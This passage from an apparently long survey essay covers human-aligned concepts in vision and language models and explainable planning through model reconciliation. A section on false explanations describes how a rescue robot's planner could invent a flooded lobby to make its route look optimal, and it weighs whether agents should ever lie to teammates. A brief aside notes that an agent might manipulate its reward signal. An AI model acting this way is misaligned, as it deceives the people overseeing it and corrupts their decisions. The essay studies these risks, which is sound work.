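| Dog and cat | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Van and car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and van | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat and van | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 6 | 1 |
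| Cat and car | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 30. With n pairs and no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 180 / 210 ≈ 0.14

The correlation is slightly positive, yet on the odd-one-out task this agent would disagree with people about all four possible triplets. From the dog, the cat and the van, for example, people would pick the van and the agent would pick the cat. The agent ranks the cat-van pair just ahead of the dog-car pair, as people do, which raises the correlation. But this doesn't affect the odd-one-out task, because the two pairs have no item in common and so never appear in the same triplet. Six pairs are far too few for a correlation of 0.14 to mean much. The 1,854 objects in THINGS make about 1.7 million pairs.

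A researcher who tries every layer of a network and reports the best one will overstate how well the network matches human concepts. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) avoids this by using one set of objects to choose the layer and another to measure the reported correlation.

### Training on human judgments

A network can be good at recognizing images and still group them strangely. In one image classifier, the activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) argues that vision models lack the broad levels of human knowledge. A model may place similar-looking dog breeds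 close together without grouping dogs and fish as animals.

The AligNet method starts with a "teacher", a large model called SigLIP that was trained on images paired with text. The researchers kept the model fixed and fitted a linear transformation of its activations, which stretches, shrinks and mixes them, to bring its odd-one-out choices on THINGS closer to people's. They fitted the transformation to the estimated probability of each human choice, so that the teacher's uncertainty would match people's. A penalty discouraged large changes, to preserve the fine distinctions the model had already learned. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

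The researchers then used the teacher in place of human participants, who would have been too expensive at the scale needed. They sorted the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, into clusters of pictures that the teacher treated as similar. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to judge them. They then trained seven other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

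To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. The three types of triplet test different levels of abstraction. The table shows the range across the seven students.

| Pictures in the triplet | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
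| One category | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The students improved most on broadly different categories, as the researchers had expected. Within a single category, they stayed below the level of human agreement, and the one that had started highest didn't improve. The other six did, which is more surprising because the teacher had learned from human choices between different kinds of object.

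For two types of triplet, the students exceeded the agreement between people. This is possible because the researchers calculated the two figures differently. A model scores a point when it picks the majority's choice, while the human figure is how often one person picks the same item as most of the other four. If four people pick the van and the fifth picks the cat, a model that picks the van gets 100% for this triplet, but the people get only 80%. A model that exceeds human agreement is therefore better than a typical person at predicting the most common answer. This doesn't make its concepts more human than a person's, and it may predict any particular person badly.

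A control experiment helps separate the effect of human judgments from that of copying a capable teacher. ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, still improved from 36.1% to 56.2% on the broad triplets when it copied a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. It reached 67.7% with the fitted teacher, so copying alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain. DINOv2, a student that had learned from images without labels, fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with the unfitted teacher but reached 68.6% with the fitted one.

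The training also moved the models' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals, and it made the models' uncertainty more like people's. Before training, a model's uncertainty about a broad triplet had a correlation of at most 0.18 with how long people took to answer. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5. The trained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images after seeing one example of each class. Apparently, a model that groups things as people do can learn more from a single example, at least with the kinds of images that people choose for such tests.

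### Human-like concepts without human judgments

Collecting human judgments may not be the only way to get this structure. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet pictures into very few classes instead of the standard 1,000. To create the classes, they found the direction in which an existing network's activations varied most and split the pictures into two classes at its midpoint. Splitting along a second direction made four classes and a third made eight, so a label with eight classes carries only three yes-or-no answers about a picture.

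Networks trained on as few as eight classes fitted brain recordings from people and macaques as well as or better than networks trained on 1,000, and they fitted human similarity judgments clearly better. A small network trained on eight classes also beat every existing vision model in the comparison, including some trained on far more data. The result held for larger networks, and even for networks trained on about 1% of the images.

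The choice of broad classes matters. When the researchers split the pictures by raw pixel values, which capture features such as brightness and contrast, the resulting networks fitted brain recordings worse than an untrained network. Classes made by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) worked nearly as well as the best automatic ones. Human concepts still shape the classes, either directly, when people define them by hand, or through a source network such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text from the web.

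The THINGS test favors coarse training, so a good score on it doesn't show that coarse training makes AligNet unnecessary. Most THINGS triplets contain three quite different objects, so they mainly test broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network had the advantage for 82% of individual objects and in all ten groups they examined, including animals and food. But each object's score depended on its similarity to all the other objects, most of which belonged to other groups. These scores don't show that the network tells one animal from another as people do, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition needs further learning. They also compared the network with existing models that weren't trained on human judgments, so their results don't show whether coarse training or AligNet works better.

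Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tried a third approach, training a model on thousands of small tasks, each with a hidden rule such as whether a picture shows something made of fabric. The model had to work out each rule from a few labelled pictures. This training made the representations of four existing networks better at predicting human choices on THINGS and, with one exception, on all three types of triplet from the AligNet study. A model trained on the same tasks without having to discover the rules usually did worse. Rules about abstract categories also helped more than rules about textures and object parts, which fits the finding about pixel-based classes. Here too the rules came from the activations of a CLIP model, so the method used no human judgments but may have inherited human concepts.

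### Language and vision-language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 freely available language models written questions, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map of 128 concepts, then measured how well it matched a map built from human choices.

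The strongest predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to follow requests. Larger models also tended to match better, but size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for other features. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, added for comparison, matched people less well than some free models that scored much lower on standard tests of ability, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more human-like concepts. Instruction tuning may have predicted better matches partly because the models had to reply with only the name of an item, which an untuned model might fail to do even if its concepts were the same. The study also compared existing models that differed in many ways, so it can't show what caused the better matches.

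With pictures, machine and human concepts can match closely even for specialized material. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), models that take both images and text rated the similarity of pairs of rocks from a set of 360 photographs. The researchers converted the ratings into a map with eight dimensions and compared those dimensions with the ones people use. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size but only 0.32 for red or green hue. When they allowed GPT-4o's map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, which suggests that the ratings already contained the information about hue but spread it across more dimensions.

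The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted how people sorted rocks into categories better than a map made from people's ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a cleaned-up version of human perception. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and a model's map could predict better by being consistent.

E, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* that a model can make the same choices as people for different reasons, so they trained vision-language models on reasons as well as choices. To produce the reasons, they used 66 dimensions, such as how metallic something is, with which earlier researchers had described the THINGS objects. For each triplet of objects, they removed one dimension at a time, found the one whose removal most changed the predicted choice, and had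 a language model write an explanation based on it.

After this training, a model with about 8 billion parameters agreed with people on 57.0% of new triplets, compared with 40.5% for the untrained version when it answered immediately and 52.3% when it reasoned first. For a model with about 30 billion parameters, training raised agreement by less than one percentage point over reasoning alone, from 55.4% to 56.2%. Both models remained well below the human ceiling of 68.7%. Telling an untrained model which dimension mattered made its answers worse. The training teaches a model to produce a plausible explanation of an average choice, but the participants never gave these explanations themselves. Checking whether an explanation describes what the model actually computes requires looking at its activations.

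### A better fit can pick the wrong model

In many comparisons, researchers first adjust each network to fit the human data, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with their teacher model. Suppose the agent that sorts by color also represents whether something is an animal or a vehicle, but gives this little weight. A fitted transformation can give that distinction more weight and color less until the agent's choices match people's. The adjusted agent then scores well even though the original still sorts by color.

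Avitan and Golan tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They fitted 20 vision models to the human choices in THINGS, then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices in place of the human ones. They refitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated them was the best at predicting new ones. Even with 4.2 million triplets to learn from, the method picked the right model less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, which is more typical of experiments, it was right less than half the time. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

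The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP often scored best when another model had produced the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values didn't help. Less flexible fitting made the true model easier to identify but predicted human choices less well, so researchers have to decide which they need. Fitting is a sensible way to build an agent whose similarities match people's, but a good score after fitting is weak evidence of which of two agents already shares the nurses' concepts. Avitan and Golan recommend testing the models on items chosen to make their predictions differ.

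### Similarity depends on context

Most of these methods assume that the similarity between two things is fixed, but it can depend on the task. An empty wheelchair and a linen trolley are similar to a robot that has to get past them, but the difference matters to a nurse whose patient can't walk.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. People who saw a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. Both answers make sense, so no fixed set of similarities could be right in every context.

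Born and colleagues built a model in which the context picture changes how much each feature counts. With a deer as context, it gives more weight to features that animals share and less to those that vehicles share. It predicted human choices up to 15% better than a version that ignored context. Models already trained with AligNet also improved. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation of their own work, and these results suggest that it makes predictions less accurate in practice. The context in this experiment was always a single picture. The method doesn't yet cover other kinds of context, such as a nurse's goals or what happened five minutes ago, which could matter just as much.

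### People don't all have the same concepts

An average over many people can hide differences between them. Suppose ten nurses judge the same triplets, and on a typical triplet six make the same choice. They may all have similar concepts and find the choices difficult. Or six may always sort by whether the robot can get past an object, and the other four by whether the object could hurt a patient. In that case, an agent trained on the majority's choices would suit six nurses very well and the other four badly, but its average score wouldn't show this.

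The AligNet study offers some evidence that people disagree partly because some triplets are difficult. People agreed most and answered fastest, in a median of 2.0 seconds, when two pictures came from one category and the third from another. They agreed least on pictures from three broadly different categories, which took them 3.3 seconds. Within each type of triplet, they also tended to be slower on those that caused more disagreement. If people disagreed only because they held firm but different concepts, they would have less reason to hesitate. But these correlations were modest, between 0.33 and 0.44, so differences in concepts could also account for much of the disagreement.

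To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the same people to judge the same triplets more than once. Someone who finds a choice difficult may change their answer, while someone with a different concept should repeat it. The large THINGS collection doesn't allow this comparison because most of its triplets were judged by only one person each. The participants in the AligNet study were 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and recruited online, so their agreement is weak evidence about people elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that concepts may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. An agent that works with one team could instead learn that team's distinctions, but it would need far more judgments from each person than these studies collected.

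### What similarity scores leave out

Two systems can treat the same things as similar but use this knowledge differently. A self-driving car's similarity table for dogs, cats, vans and cars could match people's exactly, while its software ignored the difference between animals and vehicles when deciding whether to brake. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity judgments in their study capture only one aspect of a model's knowledge and don't show how the model uses it in open-ended reasoning. To test whether the car uses the distinction between animals and vehicles, researchers would have to replace an animal with a vehicle in an otherwise identical simulated scene and see whether the car's behavior changes.

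A low score can also mislead, by exaggerating the difference between a person's concepts and a model's. Sanders and colleagues point out that the two may use the same dimensions but weight them differently. If both use the lightness and grain of rocks, but the person relies mostly on lightness and the model mostly on grain, their similarity tables may correlate poorly. Comparing the dimensions one by one, as Sanders and colleagues did, can reveal the shared dimensions and the different weights.

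We also learn little from a high score about what else the machine represents. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) predicted brain activity in macaques from a vision model's activations, then predicted the activations from brain activity much less accurately. Brain activity accounted for only 12% of the variation in their basic model's activations, although a different form of training raised this to 29%. In Been Kim's diagram, a network may cover much of H (what the brain represents) and still have a large M−H (what the network represents but the brain doesn't). Part of the imbalance may arise because the recordings came from only 168 sites and would have missed much of what the brain represents.

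### Where machines still see differently

Similarity tests mostly use clear pictures of whole objects, and a model can do well on them without seeing a scene as people do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong, though nothing suggests that they lack the concepts of a mug, steam or a letter.

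The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters for anyone forming a mental model of the machine. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can normally count them in the next, so a user who sees the model succeed once will probably expect it to succeed again.

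Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up from the picture. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how often they cause trouble in ordinary use.

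Harder tests show larger gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual abilities separately, and models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. For 61.8% of the counting questions, no model answered correctly. The models also failed many of the same questions on reading text and recognizing contours. Models with better overall scores were not always better at each ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving color. The hospital robot could therefore miscount the people in the corridor even if its concept of a crowd closely matched the nurses'.

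## Acting as people expect, or explaining why not

An agent and the people around it can share every concept they need and still disagree about the facts. If a hospital robot knows that a corridor is closed and the nurses don't, its detour will puzzle them. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, have studied two remedies. The robot can do what people expect, even if this takes more effort, or it can do what it thinks best and tell people what they don't know.

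### Two models of one robot

A planning model describes a task in enough detail for a computer to search for a solution. It contains the starting situation, the goal and the actions available to the agent. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and an optimal plan has the lowest total cost.

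People who watch the agent have their own model of where it is, what its goal is and what it can do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an optimal plan needs no explanation if the observer has the same model as the agent and can plan equally well. If the models differ, the agent's best plan may look wasteful or even impossible.

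Suppose a rescue robot has to bring medicine to someone trapped in a damaged building. A commander outside follows its position on an old map, which shows three routes with path costs of 7 through corridor A, 10 through door C and 12 up ramp B. But the robot has found that rubble blocks corridor A and that door C is locked. The commander also thinks the robot's battery is full. It is half empty, but has enough charge for any of the routes. The robot starts up ramp B, which looks to the commander like the worst of the three.

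Write R for the robot's model, O for the observer's, and best( ) for the cost of the cheapest plan in a model. Then:

cost(ramp, R) = 12 = best(R)

cost(ramp, O) = 12 > best(O) = 7

The robot and the commander agree about the ramp but disagree about the other two routes, so describing the ramp accurately would not help the commander see why the robot chose it.

### Doing what people expect

An explicable plan is one that is close to what an observer, given their own model of the agent, expects it to do. In the version that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe, the agent looks for the plan π with the lowest value of:

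cost(π, R) + f(distance from π to the nearest expected plan)

The function f grows with a plan's distance from the expected plans, so a stranger plan has to save more effort to be worth it. The expected plans are usually those that are optimal in the observer's model. The agent can't always follow one, because it may be unable to carry it out. The commander expects the robot to roll straight through corridor A, but the robot would first have to clear the rubble, which would bring the total cost to 20. If it did, it would appear on the commander's map to take the expected route.

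There are several ways to measure the distance between plans. The simplest divides the number of actions two plans share by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from 1. If the commander expects "load medicine, take corridor A, deliver medicine" and the robot takes the ramp instead, the plans share two of four distinct actions, so the distance is 0.5. This measure ignores the order of the actions. Other measures compare the situations the plans pass through, or how one action makes the next possible. Researchers can also have people score some plans and fit a formula that predicts their scores from these distances.

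Searching for an explicable plan is hard because a single action can spoil a plan that looked natural up to that point. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. A search that always extends the most natural-looking beginning can miss the best complete plan, so the method they describe keeps searching after finding a first solution, within a limit on cost.

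This calculation requires the observer's model. Researchers who don't have it can show people plans and ask them to label each action with the part of the task it seems to serve. An action that people can't label counts as inexplicable. A program trained on these labels can predict which actions in a new plan will puzzle people.

It may also be possible to change the surroundings. In another example from the book, diners expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go around them. Two barriers would lead the diners to expect the longer route. The restaurant only has to install the barriers once, while a robot that goes out of its way to look natural has to make the extra effort on every trip.

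Explicable planning also leaves the observer's mistakes uncorrected. If the robot clears corridor A without a word, the commander will still believe that door C is unlocked and may send a firefighter there.

### Correcting the observer's model

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting those parts of the observer's model that make it look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a list of simple statements, such as "corridor A is clear at the start". A correction adds one statement to the observer's list or removes one, and it must make the list agree better with the robot's. Given the robot's optimal plan π, the task is to find the smallest set of corrections E for which:

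cost(π, O + E) = best(O + E)

O + E is the observer's model after the corrections. An explanation that satisfies the equation is complete. Chakraborti and colleagues also count corrections that only narrow the gap between the equation's two sides as an explanation, but an incomplete one. They require optimality because people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the agent did this instead of something else. Telling the commander that the ramp leads to the right place would not help, because the map already shows that.

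To find the smallest set, a program starts with the observer's model and works out the best plan in it. If that plan is cheaper than the robot's, the program tries every single correction, then every pair, and so on until the robot's plan comes out best. For the rescue robot, the search goes like this:

| Corrections | Best route in the commander's model | Is the ramp optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor A, 7 | No |
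| A is blocked | Door C, 10 | No |
| C is locked | Corridor A, 7 | No |
| The battery is half empty | Corridor A, 7 | No |
| A is blocked and C is locked | Ramp B, 12 | Yes |

The robot therefore sends two messages and leaves out the battery, which does not affect the choice of route. The program can save time by first trying corrections about the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best. Here it would begin with corridor A and, once door C looked best, move to the lock. Chakraborti and colleagues prove that this shortcut never misses the shortest explanation.

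The explanation can be even shorter if the commander asks a narrower question. To answer "Why not corridor A?", the robot only has to show that the ramp is no worse than corridor A, so one correction is enough, though the commander may then ask about door C.

A short explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will think that tucking is a waste of time, and a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, fixes the problem. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think that Fetch has forgotten a step, because they don't know that tucking lowers the torso. A more durable explanation would tell them from the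 start that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. This takes one more correction, but the plan would then look right whatever else they learned about how their understanding of Fetch differs from the robot's own model.

In computer tests, Chakraborti and colleagues created the observers' models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. In two of the three types of task, the shortest complete explanation needed only one to three of the ten differences between the models. In the third, which involved deliveries, it needed at least four of the five. The search slowed sharply as the number of differences grew, because each one doubles the number of possible models. On one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, but it can stop too early.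 On two of the delivery problems it gave three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

The same approach can explain why an agent has no plan at all. If the ramp had collapsed and the robot could neither clear the rubble nor open the door, the commander would need to know why it was standing still. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to such cases in systems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The method looks for a set of constraints that can't all be met together but could be if any one were dropped.

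### Choosing between acting and explaining

Neither remedy is always better, so Sreedharan and colleagues combine them in a single calculation. The agent chooses a plan and an explanation together, to minimize:

α × (cost of the plan) + β × (cost of the explanation) + γ × (penalty for what still looks wrong)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part matters. Suppose all three are 1 and each message places a burden of m on the rescue team, in the same units as the routes. The total is then 12 + 2m for taking the ramp and explaining it, and 20 for clearing corridor A, so explaining is better if m is less than 4. m might be higher than that if the radio link is poor or if the commander is directing five other teams. The robot could also take the ramp and say nothing, which makes sense if the commander's confusion would do less harm than two interruptions.

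Mixed solutions are also possible. Suppose the robot can also force door C open, for a total cost of 15. If it reports that corridor A is blocked, the commander will expect it to use door C, and it can then do so for a total of 15 + m. A full explanation is then best if m is below 3, the mixed solution if m is between 3 and 5, and clearing corridor A if m is above 5.

Actions can sometimes replace messages. If the commander watches by video feed as the robot pushes against the locked door, the robot doesn't need to report the lock. Sreedharan and colleagues include an action's effects on the observer's beliefs in the planning model, so the agent can weigh a demonstration against a message.

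### The 2018 user studies

The 2017 tests involved no people. A 2018 follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on students in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The robot's and human's maps differed on where rubble blocked the way.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that 12 plans were correct and optimal. The 12 people given no further instructions mostly marked every difference. The other ten, who were also told to give as little information as possible, mostly produced the same minimal explanations as the search. People can evidently work out such explanations, but they may not choose to unless communication is limited. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were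 sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. Each explanation reduced their score by 5 points, and they could skip a map without penalty. There were three types of explanation: every difference between the maps, the smallest complete set, or only the differences that concerned actions in the plan. On some maps, the last type could show that the plan would work but not that it was the best one.

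The great majority of people who asked for an explanation reached the right conclusion, even when the explanation could show only that the plan would work and the right answer was therefore "workable". This last result is the most persuasive because it suggests that people were reasoning from their corrected maps. If they had trusted any robot that offered an explanation, they would have called these plans optimal too.

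The participants asked for explanations less often when the robot did what their own map suggested, as explicable planning predicts, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. The study also gives a rough idea of what it costs to avoid explanations:

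| Type of plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

On these averages, full explanations have the lowest total cost if a correction costs less than 2, and explicable plans have the lowest if it costs more than 7.5. These thresholds are approximate because the three rows come from partly different maps.

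No group in the studies judged the robot's unexpected plans without access to explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations improved people's answers. The models differed only in where the rubble was, which is easy to show on a map. A fact about the robot itself, such as Fetch's need to lower its torso, may be harder to take in. Most participants agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but none of its plans were faulty, so we don't know whether they would have trusted a faulty robot as much.

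### When either side may be wrong

In the original method, the robot is always right and the person always defers to it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for fire commanders that relaxes this assumption. In one demonstration, RADAR proposes a plan with several calls to fire chiefs and explains that a chief must be alerted before the commander deploys either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines. RADAR then changes its own model and makes a new plan.

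Newer versions use language models so that people can object in their own words. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot knows everything about the task. A conversation starts when the person interrupts, or when the robot asks about something unexpected the person did. A language model then works out who is missing which fact. If the robot is missing something, another language model updates its planning model. If the person is, the robot tells them the fact and asks them to repeat it.

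On this account, reconciliation is complete when each side can predict the other's behavior closely enough. Two partners who share the same false belief could meet that condition, so Moorman and colleagues plan to measure accuracy separately from agreement. Their paper reports no results, but it proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot organize a dinner party, each starting with true but incomplete information. The experiment would therefore test whether partners can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, but not how they settle a real disagreement.

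In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a working system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The system starts without a model of the user and infers from the user's question how their understanding differs from the robot's. If someone asks why the arm can't grasp "the greenish cup", a language model identifies the object and the action and compares them with the robot's stored knowledge. The comparison may show that the robot has no information about this kind of object, that it hasn't detected one nearby, that it has never learned the action, or that a precondition is missing according to the robot's model. It may also show that there is no obstacle.

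The user can then contradict the robot. If the robot says a microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system overwrites the robot's belief. If the robot has overlooked an object, a vision-language model may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

The experimenters tried the system themselves on the real robot, and it answered all their questions correctly. They also ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy. There, the system was always right about whether an object was missing from the robot's picture of the scene. It identified the missing precondition in 79% of runs and gave a suitable suggestion for finding an object in 78%. Many errors came from obscure labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms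 raised the success rate for identifying preconditions from 79% to 92%.

One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers each marked them, and the scores are averages of the two. Having a model mark its own answers is not ideal, though its marks agreed closely with the researcher's. Besch and colleagues leave a study with users to future work, so the direct evidence that people can draw the right conclusions from these explanations still comes mostly from older systems, in which researchers specified both models in advance.

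Letting users correct the robot also creates a risk. A user who misremembers whether the microwave is open can replace a true belief with a false one, because the system accepts what users say about preconditions without checking it. When a user reports an overlooked object, the system first looks for it in the camera image, but adds the object even if it doesn't find it there.

### What reconciliation takes for granted

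Finding the smallest explanation requires knowing what the observer believes, which researchers can only estimate from what people say and do. If the commander already knows about the lock, one of the robot's two messages is wasted. If the commander also thinks that the ramp has collapsed, the two messages leave the slow route through the rubble as the only usable one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to cope with an uncertain estimate. The agent can ask about the beliefs its explanation depends on, or learn from other people which messages make a plan seem reasonable. It can also assume that the observer knows very little, which is safer but tends to produce longer explanations.

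Corrections must also use terms the observer understands. "Corridor A is blocked" works because the commander knows what a blocked corridor is, but a robot that relies on a pattern with no human name cannot give such a simple correction.

Even people with a perfect model may need an explanation, because they can't always work out which plan is best. A person can compare three routes, but not every possible schedule for 50 ambulances. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat this as a separate reason to explain. The agent might then simplify the problem, or show what would go wrong with an alternative that the person suggests. They also note that several explanations can tie for the fewest corrections, and that people value some of these more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting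 corrections is therefore only a rough measure of how good an explanation is.

The smallest explanation can also leave out something that matters later. The battery level didn't affect the choice of route, but a commander who still thinks the battery is full may send the robot on a second trip it can't finish.

### False explanations that work

A more serious objection is that the equation for a complete explanation only requires the plan to look optimal after the corrections, even if those corrections are false. Chakraborti and colleagues add a separate rule for truth, which allows only corrections that agree with the robot's model. They acknowledge that without this rule the planner could generate explanations that are false according to its own model.

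This could easily happen with the rescue robot. Suppose that corridor A and door C both lie beyond the lobby, but the ramp doesn't. With one false message, that the lobby is flooded, the robot could remove both alternatives from the commander's model and make the ramp look optimal. The true explanation needs two messages, so a search for the shortest explanation would choose the lie if the rules allowed it. The commander might then send pumps to the lobby unnecessarily.

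Sreedharan and colleagues discuss whether an agent should ever lie to a teammate, for example to spare a busy one a complicated explanation. They report studies in which people were open to such lies if the team was certain to benefit. That condition is hard to meet, because the agent may be wrong about what is good for the team. They add that people may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie that goes wrong. They also note that lying takes more computation, since the agent must search through many more false corrections than true ones. This is a weak safeguard, because the agent can stop searching as soon as it finds a lie that works.

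In a traditional planner, an inspector can enforce the rule by comparing each correction with the robot's model, which is a readable list. This catches lies but not honest errors. If the robot's camera mistook a shadow for rubble, "corridor A is blocked" would pass the inspection and still be false. The check is also harder when a language model writes the explanation, which may not match the robot's model even if nobody intended to deceive. In tests by Besch and colleagues, about a fifth of the explanations of missing preconditions were wrong before the researchers added the dictionary. The commander, who has only the old map and the robot's messages, can't tell a true correction from a false one without another source, such as a second robot or a firefighter who has seen the lobby.

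## When beliefs can be translated from one set of concepts to another

When a robot's world model uses variables that the people around it lack, someone has to translate its beliefs before it can explain them. A translation may not exist, even if the robot and the people predict the same events. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's argument that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem called indeterminacy.

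In an invented example, a nurse and a hospital robot both predict whether the east corridor will be crowded each afternoon. The nurse believes that the chance of a crowd is the same every day but doesn't know what it is, and at first she considers every value equally likely. In the robot's model, the corridor behaves like an urn that starts with one red ball and one white one. Each afternoon a random ball comes out, and red means a crowd. The ball then goes back in with another of the same color. After c crowded afternoons out of n, both models give the same probability of a crowd on the next one:

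P(crowd) = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

If three of the first four afternoons were crowded, both models give a 4/6 chance that the fifth will be. They assign the same probability to every possible sequence of afternoons, so no record of crowds could show which is right. But the nurse's model assumes a constant tendency for afternoons to be crowded, while in the robot's model each crowd makes the next more likely. Keeping people out today would therefore make a crowd tomorrow less likely in the robot's model but not in the nurse's.

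### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

Translation matters for goals as well as beliefs. A programmer might write an agent's goal as a utility function, which scores each state of the world by how desirable it is. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, those states may not exist in its new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

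A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

He proposes a probabilistic map from each new state to the old ones. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

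value of new state s = sum over old states o of P(o | s) × U(o)

Suppose the old ontology has two states, "good", worth 1, and an alternative worth 0. The new ontology has three states, which map to "good" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| New state | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 |
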